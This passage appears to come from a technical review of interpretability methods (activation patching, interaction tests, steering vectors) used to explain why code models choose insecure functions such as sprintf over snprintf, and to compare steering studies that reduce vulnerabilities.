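More selective patches can show where the last block gets its input and which part of the block changes the margin. The table gives the recovery for models D and C, assuming that the MLP changes the margin in both. The last column covers the case where the model has already computed the choice at an earlier position and the last block's attention writes it directly into the margin.

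| Copied from the donor run | Model D | Model C | Transport by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the last block, this position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State before the last block, this position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States before the last block, earlier positions only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last attention update, with the MLP running as usual | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last MLP update only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a real model, several of these values could lie between 0 and 1. For example, a recovery of 0.7 from this position's state would suggest that most of the deciding information is already there and that attention brings in the rest. The values for this position and the earlier ones don't have to add up to 1, because the block may use the two sources jointly.

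Copying an update also avoids a weakness of direct logit attribution, which credits the MLP for information that attention supplied. If the researcher inserts the donor's attention update and recomputes the MLP's output, the recovery includes the effect of that information through the MLP.

Masking attention is another test for transport. In the last block only, the researcher prevents the position before the function name from attending to the tokens that differ between the prompts, such as the buffer sizes. Setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax keeps the sum of the remaining weights at one. If the margins of the two prompts stay as far apart as before, the last block wasn't getting the deciding information directly from those tokens. It could still have gotten it from a later token that already contained information about the size, so the researcher should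 then mask every position after the first difference.

Blocking all earlier positions at once is riskier. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token when there is nothing relevant to retrieve, so blocking that token can disrupt the transformer block for reasons unrelated to the choice. A gentler alternative is to keep the attention weights and replace the last attention update with its average over both kinds of prompt. This removes the update's information about the difference between the prompts while keeping its usual size and direction.

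None of the patches in the table separates model D from model C, because each copies the choice or its ingredients whole. To separate the two models, a researcher can replace the last block's update with an affine approximation, $A h_{L-1} + b$, fitted on many prompts, and let the final normalisation and unembedding matrix run as usual. Unlike a translator fitted to a single margin, the altered model can write whole programs, so the researcher can also check what else breaks. As with the fitted translators, model C would keep the right function names but get the wrong margins, so the researcher has to compare margins instead of counting unchanged names.

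A researcher can approximate a patch's effect locally without fitting anything. They calculate the slope of the final margin with respect to the state entering the last block, evaluated at the recipient's state, and multiply it by the donor's state minus the recipient's. This gives the change the patch would cause if the block were linear. In model D, the slope with respect to $c$ is 1 and the difference is 6, so the predicted change of 6 is exactly right.

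In model C, suppose both facts are −1 in the recipient and +1 in the donor. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1.5 + 1.5b$, which is 0 when $b$ is −1, and the slope with respect to $b$ is also 0. The predicted change in the margin is therefore 0, but the real patch changes it by 6. An error this large rules out simple re-encoding between those two states. It doesn't prove that the block combines the two facts, because a block that turned one graded danger score into a sharp yes or no would also produce it. To show that two facts matter jointly, a researcher has to vary them separately.

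### Danger and format, together and apart

Sandoval describes two influences, the danger in the code and the demand for a particular format. A two-by-two test varies them independently, using four versions of each prompt with the same programming task. The buffer sizes determine the danger, and an instruction such as "return only the code" or "answer in any form you like" sets the format demand. Ideally, the two instructions have the same number of tokens.

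With subscripts for danger and strict format, in that order, and 0 and 1 for absent and present, the interaction is

$$I = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}.$$

It is zero when the two effects simply add up. An earlier section described two ways for format to win, and made-up margins for them look like this:

| | Safe code, free format | Dangerous code, free format | Safe code, strict format | Dangerous code, strict format | Interaction |
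|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format outweighs security | 0 | +4 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Format switches security off | 0 | +4 | −6 | −6 | −4 |

In both rows the model prefers sprintf when the code is dangerous and the format is strict, so the written programs alone wouldn't show the difference between the rows. In the top row, danger adds exactly 4 to the margin under either format, but probabilities could make it look as though the strict format suppressed most of the security signal. If we consider only these two functions, danger raises the probability of snprintf from 0.5 to 0.98 under a free format but only from 0.002 to 0.12 under a strict one.

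Yan and Yao couldn't have found an effect of format, because their code-generation prompts all told the model to return only the code, without comments or other text. An experiment that varies the format while keeping the danger fixed would be the most direct test of the role of format in Sandoval's explanation. The researcher can run a first version on any model that provides log-probabilities.

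### Finding where the facts combine

An interaction in the final margins shows that the network combines danger and format somewhere, but not necessarily in the last block. In model C, if both facts start at −1, changing either one alone moves the margin by 0 and changing both moves it by 6. The final margins in model D follow the same pattern because an earlier layer has already combined the facts into $c$, and the whole effect reaches the last block through that single stored value.

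To separate these cases, the researcher can build an artificial state in which the two changes are present but have not yet had a chance to interact. Let $h_{00}$, $h_{10}$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{11}$ be the states entering the last block on the four prompts. The assembled state starts from $h_{00}$ and adds the change that each fact causes alone:

$$h^* = h_{00} + (h_{10} - h_{00}) + (h_{01} - h_{00}) = h_{10} + h_{01} - h_{00}.$$

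The researcher patches $h^*$ into the model, lets the last block run and records the margin, $m^*$. The interaction then splits into two parts:

$$I = \underbrace{(m^* - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00})}_{\text{arises in the last block}} + \underbrace{(m_{11} - m^*)}_{\text{already in the state}}.$$

In model C, the assembled state has both facts at +1, and the last block turns them into a margin of +3. In model D, $c$ is −3 in all three states used to build $h^*$, so it is also −3 in $h^*$, and the margin stays at −3.

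| | $m_{00}$ | $m_{10}$ | $m_{01}$ | $m_{11}$ | $m^*$ | Arises in the last block | Already in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | −3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Model C | −3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | 6 | 0 |
| Exactly-one variant | −3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −12 | 0 |

This test separates the two small models, unlike the logit lens, attribution and ordinary patching. It also works at earlier layers if the researcher assembles the states at every position and lets all the later blocks run. When the two facts are in different tokens, the assembled state at the embeddings equals the real one, so the state doesn't contain any of the interaction yet. The facts begin to combine at the layer where the values in the last column start to grow. The calendar experiments of Haim and McNamee suggest that this could happen well before the last block.

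In a real model, the final normalisation divides by a size that depends on everything in the state, which can create a small interaction by itself. Multiplying each margin by the size of its final state removes that effect. The model may also never produce the assembled state, and the last block could respond to it oddly. As a control, the researcher can pair the danger with something irrelevant, such as a variable's name, and check that the interaction is close to zero. At the last block, the researcher should assemble the earlier positions too, or transport could bring in facts from an unaltered run.

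*Many Repairs, One Direction*, the study of cryptographic functions, also compares joint and separate effects in code, but the comparison is of a different kind. Each test program performed ten cryptographic operations, each either secure or insecure, which gave 1,024 versions per language. The study measured how far each version's internal state lay along the steering direction, then predicted that position by adding up the shifts from single repairs. Across five models and four languages, the predictions explained between 61.5% and 99.7% of the variation, with a median of 96.8%.

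The ten repairs are separate choices in a finished program, whereas buffer size and input length both bear on one choice the model has not yet made. Also, the measurement was of a position inside the network, not the output. Near-perfect addition there is therefore compatible with buffer size and input length interacting strongly in the choice between snprintf and sprintf.

Zhou (2026) swaps states between models instead of between facts. At the first token where a base model and its instruction-tuned version disagree, Zhou runs each model's late layers on each model's earlier state, which gives four margins. A researcher could do the same with a code model and a version trained to write safer code, swapping the states just before the last block. If the choice of token depended on which model supplied the state, training would have changed what the earlier layers contribute. If it depended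 on which model supplied the last block, training would have changed how that block processes the same input. The method works only to the extent that the two models encode their states in the same way, so it doesn't fully avoid the alignment problem.

### Patches that mislead

Copying a whole state is fairly safe, because the model itself produced the donor's state. Researchers often want to copy only one direction, such as the one a probe found, to show that this direction carries the choice. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can change the output for the wrong reason.

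A small example shows how. Suppose a state has a coordinate $x$ that is +1 on prompts that lead to snprintf and −1 on the others, but no later layer reads it. A further coordinate, $y$, strongly affects the margin but is 0 on every normal prompt. Now the researcher patches along the direction halfway between them, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along $u$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the recipient and $+1/\sqrt{2}$ in the donor, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,u = (1, 1)$:

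$$(x, y) = (-1, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (0, 1).$$

The coordinate $y$ is now 1, but in normal runs it is always 0. If the margin rises by 6 for each unit of $y$, the patch raises the margin from −3 to +3. The direction then appears to carry the choice, even though $x$ has no effect on the margin and $y$ does not vary without the patch. Copying the whole state would have exposed the problem, because it would have changed $x$ to +1 but left $y$ at 0 and the margin at −3.

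A researcher who knows which directions the next component ignores can check this directly by removing the ignored part from $u$. This leaves only $y$, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer has any effect. A direction that carried the choice would still have an effect. The check is especially simple after the last block, because the margin there depends only on the direction $v$, apart from the overall scale. Any probe direction that overlaps with $v$ will move the margin there, even if the model never uses the rest of what the probe detects.

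Steering vectors carry the same risk, since they also push states along chosen directions, often further than normal runs do. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the collateral damage of activation patching, cites guidance from Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda (2024). They recommend swapping similar tokens into the prompt instead of adding random noise to the embeddings, because noise can put the model into states it would never normally reach. They also recommend measuring differences in logits rather than probabilities, because when a probability is already near zero, the effect of a component that lowers it further can be missed.

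For the snprintf question, every patch also needs a comparison patch from an unrelated donor. Chen and colleagues found that an MLP output from a random program closed 29.5% of a gap, so a recovery of 0.3 may mean very little. Setting a component's output to zero is harder to interpret than replacing it with the output from a matched run, because zero may be an abnormal value and later components may compensate. Yan and Yao, who zeroed attention heads, acknowledge that patching with values from other prompts could refine their ranking.

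### Where repairs work in code models

In their August 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yan and Yao steered the whole residual stream at the best probe layer for each vulnerability type. They also steered a few dozen of the attention heads that had most influenced the model's preference for safe code. The table gives the share of generated programs in which an analysis tool found the flaw.

| Vulnerability | Unsteered | Whole layer (layer steered) | Influential heads |
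|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 32.9% | 28.6% (11) | 27.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 23.5% (10) | 17.6% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 51.0% (9) | 33.3% |
| Missing certificate check | 5.9% | 2.0% (32) | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 39.2% (9) | 19.6% |

Steering about a third of the way through the network greatly reduced two of the five vulnerabilities. Steering the influential heads reduced both further, although those heads are scattered over many layers. Each row's figures use the steering strength and number of heads that best balanced security and working code on the test questions themselves, so they are somewhat optimistic. With settings chosen on separate data, the full method, which adds a vector for correctness, still did better than the unsteered model on four of the five vulnerability types.

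The certificate check is weak evidence for a single-layer account, although it is the only type for which the last layer was the best place to probe. A typical repair deletes one argument, `verify=False`, which makes it a local choice like the one between sprintf and snprintf. But only 9.2% of the certificate pairs differed by a single small edit, and half were substantial rewrites. There were also only 51 test tasks, so the fall from 5.9% to 2.0% means a change from three flawed programs to one. In addition, the vector was added at layer 32, apparently the output of the last block, where a push towards certain tokens is bound to affect them.

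Yan and Yao zeroed one head at a time, so they did not measure interactions between heads. If two heads each supplied one of the facts in model C, zeroing either could look decisive on some prompts and irrelevant on others, and we couldn't tell why from the average across prompts.

Another of their results gives a reason to doubt that a successful repair identifies the original fault. They gave the model written hints about vulnerabilities to avoid, and selected the prompts on which the hints turned a flawed program into a safe one. At the most influential head, the hints changed the activations in a direction almost orthogonal to the steering vector (absolute cosine below 0.02 for all five vulnerability types). So the vector produces safer code without reproducing the change that successful hints cause at that head. A successful vector at the last layer could likewise work around the original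 fault without correcting it.

*Many Repairs, One Direction*, from October 2026, also steered in the middle of the network. It covered ten kinds of misuse, many of them local choices, such as whether to use SHA-1 or the stronger SHA-256. In the same Llama model, it added one shared vector after block 14, counting from zero, with 17 blocks still to run. The share of programs that used the function securely rose from 62.1% to 77.1%, and fell to 33.2% when the vector was reversed. In the other four models, adding a vector at an intermediate layer raised secure use by 5.3 to 10.8 percentage points.

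These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that security information has no effect before the final layer. When the study added a security direction in the middle of the model, the later blocks turned it into different function calls. But the added direction was as long as the typical distance between a program's average state and the mean over all programs, which may be larger than anything the model produces by itself. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the model's own signal may be too faint to have the same effect.

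The study also rebuilt a vector like Sandoval's from 144 pairs of instructions that asked for secure and insecure versions of the same function. In Llama, this vector raised secure use to 66.6%, and across the five models its gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 points. The study's own vector achieved more, but the comparison applied both at the same middle layer and strength, and *Many Repairs, One Direction* notes that each method might do better with its own settings. The comparison does not show how the rebuilt vector would have done at the last layer.

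Wendlinger and colleagues also found a strong effect in the middle layers, at layers 13 to 15, when they counted how often a vector changed a model's choice between a secure and an insecure program. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* explains the cause differently, saying that models learn vulnerable patterns and actively use them as they generate code. This is closer to Blain and Noiseux's explanation, a habit learned from unsafe code, than to the idea that a security signal is outweighed by format at the end of the network.

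The steering studies give little support to a single-layer account of insecure code in general. They don't rule one out for snprintf, since none of them patched the last block or tracked that function name. They also chose their layers mostly by probing, and the layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to intervene. A direct comparison would add the same vector at every layer of one model, scaled to the spread of the states at each layer, and test it on C prompts that need snprintf. Even then, a peak at the last layer could reflect only how well the states there align with the unembedding matrix, as the Gemma steering results suggested. Only the patches before the last block and the assembled states could show what that block computes.
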